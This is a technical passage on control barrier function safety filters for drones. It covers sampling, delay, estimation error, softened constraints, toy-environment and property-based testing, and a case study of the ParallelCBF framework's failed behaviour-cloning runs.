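The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a flight computer checks it every T seconds and keeps each command constant until the next check. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, note that satisfying the condition only at the checks does not guarantee safety.

The size of the problem depends on α. Suppose a drone follows velocity commands perfectly and flies straight at a wall at αh, the fastest speed the filter allows. If it holds that speed for the T seconds until the next check, it covers αhT, so it hits the wall before that check if αT is greater than 1. At 25 checks a second, this simple drone is safe for any α up to 25 per second. The problem is worse when dh/dt can change between checks, for example because the drone is still gaining speed.

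Breeden and colleagues give several conditions that remain valid between checks. With h positive inside the safe set, one of them is

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T) · h + ηT/2

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and η is the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall. If dh/dt falls at that rate for the whole interval, it ends up ηT lower, and its average over the interval is ηT/2 lower. The last term compensates for this loss in advance. With η = 2.5 m/s², the term is 0.05 m/s at 25 checks a second and 0.005 m/s at 250. The required margin is at most half of what a more direct extension of earlier methods needs.

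Another way to handle the gaps between checks is the filter in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), which predicts h at the next check, compares it with the current value, and adds a buffer for what happens in between. A designer can also accept small violations. According to *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a slightly enlarged set stays forward invariant if the error from holding each command is small enough, and fast sampling keeps that error small.

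Fast sampling is now practical on a drone. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an onboard computer runs the filter 250 times a second on a real quadrotor. At 2 m/s, the drone would move 8 mm between checks.

### Delay

Checking more often does not help if each command takes effect late. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated car that follows another. The safety filter works when the car responds immediately. With a one-second delay, the same filter lets the car get too close, even when the car in front drives at constant speed.

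Delay also limits the choice of α. If the drone in the earlier example follows velocity commands perfectly but τ seconds late, starts from rest, and always takes the highest speed the filter allows, its margin obeys dh/dt = −α · h(t − τ). A standard result on delay equations shows that h stays positive only if ατ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, α can be at most 3.7 per second, a much stricter limit than the 25 that sampling alone imposes. Raising α to reduce the effect of disturbances may therefore cause a violation when the drone responds late.

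Molnar and colleagues compensate for the delay by predicting the system's future state. The controller stores the commands it sent during the last τ seconds, which have not yet taken effect. It uses the model to calculate the state those commands will produce by the time a new command can act, then applies the barrier condition to that state. No new command can change the motion before then, so the guarantee also requires that the commands already sent when the filter starts keep the system safe.

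The prediction can also be wrong. In the car example, the controller's prediction was based on the car in front keeping its speed, and the following car violated its limit when the car in front braked. Molnar and colleagues restored safety by allowing for braking of up to 2.5 m/s² during the delay, slightly more than the actual 2 m/s². *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) states that prediction requires accurate knowledge of both the delay and the system's dynamics, and adds a margin for errors in either. Compensating for delay therefore makes the guarantee more dependent on the model.

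### Too little control authority

*Control authority* is how strongly the available commands can change the drone's motion. Rahmadiansah repeated the three-obstacle simulation with different limits on acceleration along each axis. At 0.75 m/s² and above, the drone kept its clearance. At 0.5 m/s², the filter found no solution at 352 recorded time steps, and the drone went 1.4 m into a forbidden zone about 1.65 m in radius. A real drone would have hit the obstacle at the zone's centre. This run also had the lowest tracking error, 0.40 m compared with 0.83 m at the next limit, because the drone did not make the detours needed for safety.

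A quadrotor may have enough thrust to stop but be unable to point it in the right direction in time. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (Shi, Wen and Liu, 2026) examines the braking-distance barrier function from earlier, h = s − v²/(2a). This function is correct for a drone that can brake immediately in any direction, but a real quadrotor has to rotate first, and it keeps approaching the obstacle while it does.

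Let φ be the angle between the thrust and the direction away from the obstacle, and let ω be the drone's maximum turning rate. While φ is more than 90 degrees, the thrust cannot slow the approach. The drone therefore loses at least

(φ − π/2) · v/ω

metres before it can begin to brake. At a turning rate of 3.05 radians per second, the value for Shi and colleagues' simulated drone, the worst case is about 0.51 seconds of travel, or 2.6 m at 5 m/s. In the stopping example, a drone that is tilted 0.25 radians towards the wall and turns at the same rate needs 0.08 seconds just to return to level. It covers 16 cm in that time. The loss depends on both tilt and speed, so a fixed margin large enough for the worst case wastes space in most other states.

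Shi and colleagues tested the simple barrier function on a more detailed simulated quadrotor with motor lag and a separate attitude controller. It failed in two of three scenarios, in 3 of 20 flights in one and 5 of 20 in the other. Their own version, which accounts for turning time when calculating the braking distance, completed every flight. However, this version is very conservative when the thrust points the wrong way. With 4 m of clearance and the thrust at right angles to the escape direction, it limits the approach speed to 1.3 m/s, although a simulated escape manoeuvre succeeded from 8.3 m/s.

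### A wrong state estimate

A filter calculates h from an estimated position and velocity. If the only error is in position and never exceeds ε, the true distance can fall to −ε even when the filter keeps the estimated distance above zero. Errors in velocity or tilt are harder to handle because they also change the calculated effect of each command.

In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested a standard filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The filter let the vehicle leave its safe set when they added a constant offset to the measured pitch angle. It failed the same way when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and pitch.

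Their *measurement-robust* control barrier function evaluates the condition at the estimated state and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε · (L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

where ε is the largest possible estimation error, ‖u‖ is the size of the command, and L₁ and L₂ measure how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. The margin grows with the size of the command because a strong command does more harm if the vehicle's orientation is wrong. This filter kept the Segway safe in both tests. In a follow-up, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, demonstrated the approach on a physical Segway that used an onboard stereo camera.

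The method needs a valid ε for every state in the safe set. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research usually studies average error, which provides no such bound. A fixed bound also may not stay valid for long. Many drones estimate their position by combining a camera with motion sensors, and *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this estimate drifts between GPS updates. Without a margin for the drift, the safety guarantee can become meaningless. Research on this problem continues in papers such as *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026).

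Real drones face several of these problems at once. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023) combined margins for disturbances, measurement errors and sampling in one condition and tested it on a simplified model of a wheeled robot.

### When the filter has no solution

Every added margin rules out some commands, and eventually none may be left. With one obstacle, the filter can test for this by comparing the strongest available acceleration away from the obstacle with the acceleration the barrier condition requires. With several obstacles, the drone may be able to satisfy each condition alone but not all of them together, because avoiding one obstacle means flying towards another.

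Many proofs assume that the quadratic program always has a solution. Both Rahmadiansah and Qi et al. state this as a condition of their theorems. When a solver stops without an answer, it is also hard to tell whether the numerical method failed or no safe command exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that this is because common solvers improve an answer step by step until it meets a numerical tolerance. For a single safety condition, the paper offers an algorithm that determines whether a safe command exists in a fixed number of steps.

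The flight software has to send a command even when the filter returns none. In that case, Rahmadiansah's simulation sends the tracking controller's original command, capped at the acceleration limit. The cap keeps the command within what the motors can deliver, but the command doesn't account for obstacles. The drone received this fallback command during the 352 failures.

Many developers avoid the problem by *softening* the constraint. They add a variable δ, called slack, that measures how far the command falls short of the condition, and they penalise it heavily:

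minimise ½‖u − û‖² + pδ²  subject to  dh/dt + αh ≥ −δ

As before, û is the policy's command and u is the corrected one. The program now has a solution whenever some command respects the motor limits. If no safe command exists, the filter chooses one that comes about as close to meeting the condition as the motor limits allow. That command can still fall far short, but it is usually better than an error message or the policy's unfiltered command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the state constraints in their predictive filter, and report that this improved the simulation results and allowed the real flights to succeed.

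Dean and colleagues warn that a softened filter does not necessarily enforce the safety constraint. With the quadratic penalty above, the filter can violate the condition even when a safe command exists. Suppose the command changes dh/dt one for one, p is 100, and the policy's command misses the condition by 2 m/s. The optimal solution then has a slack of 2 / (1 + 2p), or about 0.01 m/s. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalise the slack itself as well as its square. If the penalty on the slack itself is large enough, the slack is zero whenever a safe command exists. They still attribute the few violations during simulated training, which occurred in about 0.22% of steps, to softening.

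Softening the constraint preserves part of the guarantee. A slack of δ affects the barrier condition in the same way as a disturbance of size d, so if the slack never exceeds D, the drone goes no more than D/α beyond its limit. However, the developer usually can't know D before the flight, and the slack is largest when the drone has too little thrust to avoid an obstacle. A hard constraint produces a visible error when it has no solution, but a softened filter returns a command as usual, so a violation may go unnoticed unless the software records the slack.

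### Verifying a neural controller

Another approach is to prove that the neural network itself is safe. Verification software can divide the safe set into small regions and calculate bounds on the network's commands in each one. It then uses a model of the drone to check that no command within those bounds can take the drone out of the set. A successful proof covers every state in the set, while test flights can only sample some of them.

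The proof applies to the network combined with a model of the drone, and the real drone can behave differently from that model. Suppose that a proof uses a braking acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and shows that the network always begins to brake at least 0.80 m from the wall. If the real drone brakes 10% less sharply, it can end up 9 cm past the wall, even though the proof contains no mistake and the network began to brake at the proven distance.

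The barrier function that Shi and colleagues criticise has the same weakness. It guarantees safety for a drone that can brake immediately in any direction, but the more detailed simulated drone crashed or failed to reach its goal in some flights because it had to turn before braking.

A stronger proof covers many possible models, which requires the software to show that the drone stays in the safe set for every error w within a bounded set. The proof applies to the real drone as long as its errors stay inside that set and the model has the right variables. To account for delay, for example, the model must track commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. A larger set of errors makes the proof more widely applicable but harder to obtain, because the network has to be safe in the worst case.

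The set has to come from measurements. Shi and colleagues' theorem relies on a maximum turning rate and a response lag, which they fitted to 108 test manoeuvres by their simulated quadrotor. To apply the theorem to a real drone, an engineer would have to measure both on that aircraft.

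## What can a toy environment test before a long training run?

Every safety guarantee depends on the software matching the equations. A single flipped sign breaks that match and can be hard to trace in a full simulator. If a drone still crashes after two days of training, the cause could be the filter, the learning algorithm, the reward or the simulator. A toy environment rules out most of these. It also runs in seconds, and the developer knows the right answer before starting.

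### Why start small

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) points out that faults in reinforcement learning programs often produce no error message. The algorithm may partly compensate for a fault, so the policy only scores lower. On a new drone task, nobody knows what score a correct program would reach, so a low score does not prove that the program has a fault.

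A toy problem with a known answer lets developers check whether an algorithm works before a long training run. The first item in PyTorch's *Debugging RL*, a checklist for users of the machine-learning library, is whether the developer has tried the algorithm on toy problems whose best possible return is known. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise recommends a first experiment whose outcome the researcher can confidently predict. Even these simple tests often produce surprises. Baird's counterexample, a 1995 environment with only seven states, makes a standard learning rule diverge. When researchers later used it to test a method that converges in theory, the results varied so much from run to run that the method converged very poorly.

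Toy environments also need little compute. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm in 35 seconds on one laptop core. The same algorithm took four CPU days on an Atari video game, about 10,000 times as long. Some findings carried over to harder tasks. Performance in the toy environment depended strongly on the length of the time step, and tuning it in more complex environments raised performance by as much as 100%.

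### Choosing a toy

The simplest toy environment for testing a safety filter is a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity and must stay outside a circle. The point has no motors, tilt or momentum, so if it enters the circle, the fault is almost certainly in the barrier function, the filter or the code that connects them.

In a *double integrator*, such as Yuan and colleagues' vertical quadrotor, the command sets acceleration instead of velocity. A barrier function that depends only on position works for the point and circle but fails here, because the command does not directly change dh/dt. An example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that even unlimited force does not help. In code, this mistake may appear as a division by zero or a filter that never changes the command. The double integrator therefore tests whether the barrier function accounts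 for braking distance.

The *cart-pole* is a cart on a track with a hinged pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. To travel right, the cart first has to move left so that the pole leans right. A quadrotor also has to tilt before it can move sideways. The cart-pole can test whether a filter that limits the cart's position leaves enough room for the initial move left.

A *gridworld* is a small grid of cells that an agent moves through one step at a time. It has so few states that a developer can calculate the best action in each one, so it is useful for testing the learning algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents similarly small tasks that each test one thing. In one, the agent can earn a reward of 1 by a safe two-step route, or take a shortcut that is equally likely to earn 1 or −100. The shortcut averages −49.5, but an algorithm that handles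 chance incorrectly may still choose it.

Another task from Freire and colleagues tests how an algorithm treats the end of an episode (one simulated attempt at a task). The agent can keep going until time runs out or stop early. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the first version, so the agent should continue, and -1 in the second, so it should stop. They tried three implementations of the same imitation-learning algorithm. Two matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second, while the third succeeded only in the second. Each implementation was biased towards long or short episodes regardless of the reward.

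A drone crash usually ends the episode, so a poorly designed reward can favor crashing. Suppose the drone loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, with no penalty for crashing. A crash after 10 steps scores −10, while a successful 50-step flight scores −50, so even a correct algorithm will teach the drone to crash.

The smallest toy environments are *probe environments*, which test one part of a learning algorithm at a time. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the documentation of the open-source library AgileRL, describes a sequence of five. The value network in the table estimates future reward.

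| Probe | What the algorithm should learn | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, constant reward of 1 | The value is 1 | The value network's loss function |
| Reward depends on the observation | A different value for each observation | The value network's learning |
| Reward arrives later | The discounted value | Discounting |
| Reward depends on the action | The better action | The policy's loss function or updates |
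| Reward depends on both | The better action for each observation | The overall algorithm, batching or settings |

Each probe needs only 1,000 to 5,000 learning steps. The code in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* includes the correct values, so a program can check the result.

### A safety filter worked by hand

Let r be the point's position relative to the centre of a circle of radius R, in metres. The policy's desired velocity is û, and the filter returns a velocity u. Ma and colleagues use the barrier function

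h = |r|² − R²

which is zero on the circle and positive outside it. Because the point moves at velocity u, h changes at a rate of 2r · u, where the dot is the scalar product. The barrier condition dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 becomes

2r · u + αh ≥ 0

Suppose the point is at r = (2, 0), with R = 1 and α = 1 per second, and the policy asks to fly straight at the centre at 2 m/s, so û = (−2, 0). Then:

1. h = 2² − 1² = 3.
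2. The desired velocity changes h at a rate of 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8.
3. The left side of the condition is −8 + 3 = −5. It is negative, so the filter has to act.
4. Any allowed velocity must satisfy 4uₓ + 3 ≥ 0, so uₓ must be at least −0.75.
5. The closest allowed velocity to (−2, 0) is (−0.75, 0).

In general, if the left side of the condition has a negative value c at û, the filter returns

u = û − c · r / (2|r|²)

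Here the correction is 5 × (2, 0) / 8 = (1.25, 0), which again gives (−0.75, 0).

To turn this into a test, the developer passes these numbers to the filter and checks that the result matches (−0.75, 0), apart from rounding. The test should call the code that the training run will use, because a separate copy may not contain any mistake in that code.

A wrong answer often points to its cause. If the filter returns (−2, 0), the code may have measured position from the point to the obstacle instead of from the obstacle to the point. That flips the sign of r, so the filter lets the point approach at full speed and slows it when it leaves. An answer of (0.75, 0) suggests that the code subtracts αh instead of adding it, and (−1.5, 0) suggests a missing factor of 2 in the rate of change.

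This test also misses some mistakes because R and α are both 1. It passes even if the code omits α or fails to square R. A second test could use r = (1.2, 1.6), û = (−1.2, −1.6), R = 1.5 and α = 2, for which the correct answer is (−0.525, −0.7).

A few more cases, again with R = 1 and α = 1, cover the filter's main behaviours:

| Position | Desired velocity | Correct velocity | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
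| (2, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | A slow approach is allowed |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−0.75, 1) | Sideways motion is unaffected |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | The point stops on the circle |
| (0.5, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0.75, 0) | A point inside the circle moves out |

### A test list

A training run also depends on the code around the filter. These tests cover the most common faults:

| Test | Correct result | Fault it catches |
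|---|---|---|
| Give the filter the hand-worked cases | The calculated velocities | Sign errors and missing factors |
| Send 1 m/s through the whole system for 0.1 s | The point moves 0.1 m | Unit errors |
| Run one, two and three drones together | Each gets the command it would get alone | Batch-shape errors |
| Request a safe command | The filter returns it unchanged | Needless changes |
| End flights at the goal, in a collision, outside the arena and at the time limit | Four different labels | Wrong termination labels |
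| Run the same seed twice | Identical flights | Non-reproducible seeds |
| Feed in a collision rate above the stopping threshold | Training stops | Stop rules that do not fire |

Unit errors usually occur where one component passes data to another, so a test of the filter alone can miss them. If the position arrives in centimetres while R is in metres, the filter calculates h as 200² − 1² = 39,999. It then treats the obstacle as very far away and lets the point fly straight at it.

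Batch-shape errors arise because simulators store many drones in one array, one per row. Suppose the filter calculates one correction factor per drone and multiplies the array of positions by these factors. With three drones in two dimensions, the shapes don't match and the NumPy library reports an error. With two drones, the shapes match by accident, and NumPy multiplies both drones' x-coordinates by the first drone's factor and both y-coordinates by the second's. With one drone, the answer is correct, so a developer who tests only one drone would miss the problem.

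Trying to make the solver more stable can cause the filter to alter commands that are already safe. For example, adding a penalty of 0.05|u|² to the filter's usual objective, ½|u − û|², shrinks every safe command by about 9%. The point stays outside the circle, but the policy trains with a drone that always flies slower than commanded.

Termination labels affect both the safety statistics and the learning. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, originally had a single "done" flag, which could mean that the agent had solved the task, that time had run out or that the physics simulation had broken down. Newer versions use separate flags for a true ending and a time limit. If a drone receives a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a flight that could continue indefinitely has a future value of 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a crash sets that value to zero.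 A successful arrival and a collision are both true endings, so a safety test still needs a separate label for the cause.

A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed should reproduce the same flight. Gymnasium has separate seeds for the environment and for randomly sampled actions, so setting only one of them may not be enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate generators for the agent and the environment. If they share one, a larger neural network uses more random numbers when it starts, which changes the drone's starting position. A difference between two policies' results could then come partly from their different starting positions.

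Mistakes in stop rules are easy to miss because the rules do nothing during a normal run. A test in the toy environment should include a missing value as well as a high one. In most programming languages, comparing "not a number" (NaN) with a threshold gives "false", so a rule meant to stop training when the collision rate exceeds 1% won't stop it if the rate is NaN.

### Property-based testing

A hand-worked test covers only one input. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of an absolute-value function and a test that checks only that the absolute value of 0 is 0. If a fault changes the function's condition "x ≥ 0" to "x = 0", the test still passes, even though the function now returns −5 for an input of 5.

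*Property-based testing* checks whether a stated property holds for many generated inputs. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), each test has a *generator* that draws the inputs and an *oracle* that checks whether each output satisfies the property. Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, the library searches for a simpler input that also fails, so the developer might examine a point at (1, 0) instead of one at (1.0837, −0.2261). According to *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026), a programmer cannot fit the code to the test inputs because the library creates them during the run.

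For the point and circle, useful properties include:

- The returned velocity satisfies the barrier condition.
- The filter returns a safe velocity unchanged.
- No other allowed velocity is closer to the desired one.
- If the whole scene is rotated, the answer rotates by the same angle.
- A point that starts outside the circle stays outside.

The last property might seem too strict, given the gaps between the filter's checks. In this toy, however, we can prove that it holds at every step. If the point keeps velocity u for a time step T, its new barrier value is

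h + T(2r · u) + T²|u|²

The filter ensures that the middle term is at least −αTh, and the last term is never negative. The new value is therefore at least (1 − αT)h, which cannot be negative if αT is at most 1. With α = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a violation larger than a rounding error must come from a bug.

The generator should draw only valid inputs. Naziri and colleagues note that a failure on an invalid input is usually a false alarm. For example, the filter's formula divides by zero at the centre of the circle, where r is zero. This is a bug only if the safety contract covers starting points inside the obstacle.

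Random inputs can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of states, 100 independent random draws have a 37% chance of missing it, and 1,000 draws have a 0.004% chance. Simple simulations are fast enough to test many draws. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) ran 9,870 short simulations of an air traffic control system in about 1.4 seconds.

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 Python projects. On average, each property-based test caught about 50 times as many faults as a conventional unit test, which checks specific examples. Of the faults property-based tests caught, 76% appeared within the first 20 inputs. The projects had far more unit tests, so those tests still caught more faults in total, and hand-worked examples are therefore worth keeping. Canedo gives the totals as 1,365 for unit tests and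 467 for property-based tests, out of 1,610 detected faults.

### Checking that a pass means something

A faulty program can satisfy a property. Naziri and colleagues describe a sorting function that loses some elements but passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order. Similarly, a filter that always returns zero velocity will keep the point outside the circle forever. According to Canedo, code that does too little satisfies safety properties as easily as correct code does. Canedo therefore requires every group of tests to include at least one that checks more than a safety limit, for example that an expected event happens exactly once. For a filter, this test can check that safe commands stay unchanged.

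A test can also pass because the situation it is meant to check never occurs. Engineers who verify computer chips call this a *vacuous* pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always indicate a real problem. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the idea to simulations of physical systems. In the toy environment, a policy that never approaches the circle passes vacuously.

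One control is to switch off the filter and confirm that collisions occur. In the worked example, the unfiltered point starts 1 m from the circle and flies at 2 m/s, so it should hit the circle after 0.5 seconds. If the program reports no collision, either its collision detector is faulty or the policy is not steering the point where the developer thinks. With the filter on, h falls as 3e^(−t), so the point should be about 1.45 m from the centre after one second and 1.01 m after five. It then stays just outside the circle, because the filter removes the inward part of the velocity and the velocity has no sideways part to carry the point around. This stall is expected and does not indicate a bug.

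The policy in this control should steer toward the obstacle, because most random flights would miss it and so not test the filter. If the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 m, a point that starts 10 m from its centre and flies straight in a random direction has only about a 3% chance of hitting it.

Another control is to count how often the filter changes a command. Suppose the point starts 5 m from the centre and every original command is to fly inward at 2 m/s, with R = 1, α = 1 and 10 steps a second. The condition fails once the point is closer than 2 + √5, or about 4.24 m. In a 10-second flight, the filter should therefore leave the first 4 commands alone and change the other 96. A count of zero suggests that the filter is disconnected, and a count of 100 means that it also changes safe commands.

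The expected count applies only to one filter design. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that how often a filter intervenes depends on how the designer writes the barrier function and the filter. With α = 2, for example, the filter should first act at 2.41 m and change 87 commands, even though the circle is the same.

The most direct way to check the tests is to plant a fault and see whether they catch it, which is called *mutation testing*. *Etna* (2026), a platform for evaluating property-based tests, uses this method instead of measuring how much of the code the tests run, because running more code does not always find more bugs. The table shows how three of the tests would respond to five faults. The hand-worked test uses R = 1, and the others use R = 1.5 and a policy that steers at the obstacle.

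| Planted fault | Hand-worked answer | Point stays outside | Safe commands unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of r flipped | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Factor of 2 missing | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| R not squared | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Filter always returns zero | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Safe commands shrunk by 9% | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Each of the three tests catches a fault that the other two miss. The missing factor of 2 has the same effect as doubling α, so the point approaches the circle faster than the developer intended but never enters it. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) counts a fault as caught only if it causes a violation of the stated property. By that standard, no test of whether the point stays outside the circle could catch the missing factor.

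The table also assumes that the test measures distance independently. If the code uses R where it should use R squared, and R is 1.5, the filter lets the point come within 1.22 m of the centre, 28 cm inside the circle. Comparing the distance with 1.5 m catches this, but a test that calls the program's own function for h misses it, because that function contains the same mistake and still returns a positive number.

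Canedo found this problem in a real test of simulated aircraft circling while they wait to land. A planted fault reduced their speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the circuit 24% narrower. The test allowed an error of only 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When Canedo changed the test to use the officially published speed, it caught 8 more of the 46 faults planted in that part of the program.

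## What did one framework learn from testing on a two-dimensional toy?

Testing in a two-dimensional toy environment exposed two problems in ParallelCBF, the framework that Ma, Yang and Lu released in May 2026. Ma and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a scripted teacher, a program that flies the simulated drone by fixed rules. The policy never reached the goal in 200 flights. The software also misreported these failures at first, recording every flight as a collision when every flight had ended outside the arena. Both problems appeared before the longest stage of training and involved no aircraft.

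### Four layers and two barriers

ParallelCBF divides a training program into four layers with fixed interfaces, so that a developer can replace one without changing the others.

| Layer | Job | Contents of the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulates the drone and reports violations | A point and one circular obstacle |
| Safety filter | Corrects the policy's commands | A filter with two barrier functions |
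| Algorithm | Trains the policy | A placeholder that acts at random |
| Operations | Stops bad runs and keeps records | Stop rules, failure logs, dataset checks |

With r as the drone's position relative to the obstacle and R as the sum of their radii, the filter's two barrier functions are

h_hard = |r|² − R²

h_soft = |r| − R − D(v)

The hard barrier, which is the one from the worked example, prevents contact. The soft barrier adds a margin D that depends on the velocity v, to allow for braking distance and motor lag. A drone flying at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m during a 0.1-second delay and another 0.4 m while braking at 5 m/s², so D should be at least 0.6 m at that speed. Ma and colleagues recommend that the route planner use the same margin, because otherwise it may choose routes that the filter blocks.

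The first release has 39 tests, which take 1.67 seconds on one processor thread. The property-based tests generate about 1,000 random configurations. Others run batches of one, two and four drones, repeat 100-step flights with the same seed, or save and reload parts of the program. The team found that developers are more likely to run tests reliably when the tests finish this quickly.

### Pass criteria fixed before training

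*Pre-registration* means writing down the criteria for success before a run starts, which guards against relaxing them after a disappointing result. In ParallelCBF, the developer lists the reward terms, training stages and failure thresholds in a file. The software then computes the file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string that changes if anyone edits the file. Stop rules, which the framework calls watchdogs, take their thresholds from this file. When one fires, the software halts the run and saves the most recent measurements.

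A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not when they recorded it. ParallelCBF stores the hash in the run's own records, so a team could in principle rewrite both the file and the hash. To convince outsiders, the team would have to publish the hash before training.

Ma and colleagues set their criterion for the first test flights at 85% success over 200 episodes, half in open space and half with a single fixed obstacle.

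### The demonstrations and the dry run

The training method was *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to reproduce a teacher's commands from recorded flights. The scripted teacher made 50,000 attempts, and the team kept the 31,415 that passed its acceptance test. The team ran more attempts in the harder scenes because it expected to reject more of them, based on acceptance rates from a dry run of 1,000 episodes.

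| Scene | Attempts | Accepted | Dry-run rate | Actual rate | Standard error of dry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 9,000 | 8,971 | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4 points |
| One fixed obstacle | 18,000 | 13,240 | 72.5% | 73.6% | 2.3 points |
| Several obstacles | 13,000 | 5,796 | 40.0% | 44.6% | 3.1 points |
| Moving obstacle | 10,000 | 3,408 | 31.0% | 34.1% | 3.4 points |
| All | 50,000 | 31,415 | 60.7% | 62.8% | 1.3 points |

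Ma and colleagues conclude that a dry run of this size can systematically underpredict the rates in harder scenes. They calculate that the rate with several obstacles was 10.6 standard deviations above its prediction, but this accounts only for chance variation in the full campaign's 13,000 attempts and treats the dry run's 40% as exact.

If the dry run used the same mix of scenes as the campaign, its 40% came from only 260 episodes. The last column of the table is calculated on that assumption. The predicted rates support it, because under this mix they correspond to whole numbers of accepted flights: 261 of 360, 104 of 260 and 62 of 200. With both sources of error included, the actual rate was about 1.5 standard errors above the prediction for several obstacles and 0.9 for moving ones, so both differences could be due to chance.

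The team's advice to use a larger dry run is still sound. Running about 2,500 episodes with several obstacles would reduce the standard error for that case to one percentage point. Treating dry-run rates as soft lower bounds, as the team also suggests, could mislead because the next dry run's rate is about as likely to be too high as too low.

The 85% criterion was also strict, because the teacher's own acceptance rate averaged only 86.6% over the two kinds of scene in the test. If acceptance means success, a policy as good as the teacher would fall below 85% by chance in about one test in five. Pre-registration stops a team from moving a threshold later, but it doesn't ensure that the threshold is sensible.

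### Two networks, no successes

The first policy was a small recurrent network with about 65,000 parameters, which carried a memory from one time step to the next. Its training loss, which measures how far its commands differ from the teacher's, fell from 0.368 after the first pass through the data to 0.082 after the tenth, then levelled off, ending at 0.0595 after the thirtieth. The policy failed the test flights, and a watchdog stopped the program before reinforcement learning began.

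Ma and colleagues concluded from the loss curve that the network was too small. They replaced it with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 3.17 million parameters and access to the last 64 time steps. They left the other three layers unchanged, and all of the project's tests, by then 49, still passed. The validation loss, measured on demonstrations held back from training, reached 0.00603 after 49 passes through the training data.

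The Transformer then flew the same 200-episode test:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 0 |
| Hit an obstacle | 0 |
| Left the arena | 200 |
| Ran out of time | 0 |

The new network fixed only the high loss, although Ma and colleagues write that it resolved the convergence failure. The first policy had triggered the stop rule by flying badly, and the second failed the same criterion. If the team had pre-registered a validation loss instead of a success rate as the criterion, the Transformer could have passed and gone on to the next stage of training.

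One of the stop rules also failed. It was meant to detect *overfitting*, in which a network partly memorises its training examples, but an error in the code that loads the pre-registered settings had disabled it. By the end of training, the Transformer's loss on the training data was 0.00150, about a quarter of its validation loss, which suggests overfitting. The hash could not reveal the loading error because it only checks whether the settings file has changed. A stop-rule test that used the loaded settings would have caught the error. The fault probably did little harm here, since the validation loss had levelled off rather than risen and the team flew the version with the lowest validation loss.

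### Covariate shift

Ma and colleagues attribute the exits to *covariate shift*, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters in use. The teacher always stays inside the arena, so its demonstrations contain no examples of returning from the edge. Once small errors take the learned policy off the teacher's usual paths, it has no similar examples to draw on, and its actions may take it farther away.

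A simple calculation shows why the validation loss can miss this. The average demonstration is about 130 steps long. Suppose that a policy makes an error of 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction. Its final deviation depends on how it responds to being off course:

| Response to a deviation | Deviation after 130 steps |
|---|---|
| Removes 5% of it at each step | 2 cm |
| Ignores it | 13 cm |
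| Adds 5% to it at each step | 11.3 m |

On the teacher's path, there is no deviation to respond to, so all three policies make the same 1 mm error and have the same validation loss. Their differences appear only in a flight where each command affects the next state.

Researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the gap in performance between an imitator and its expert can grow with the square of the task's length. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the gap can be much larger when commands are continuous, as they are for a drone. They constructed problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. On these problems, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from the expert's demonstrations still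 makes exponentially larger errors in use than on its training data.

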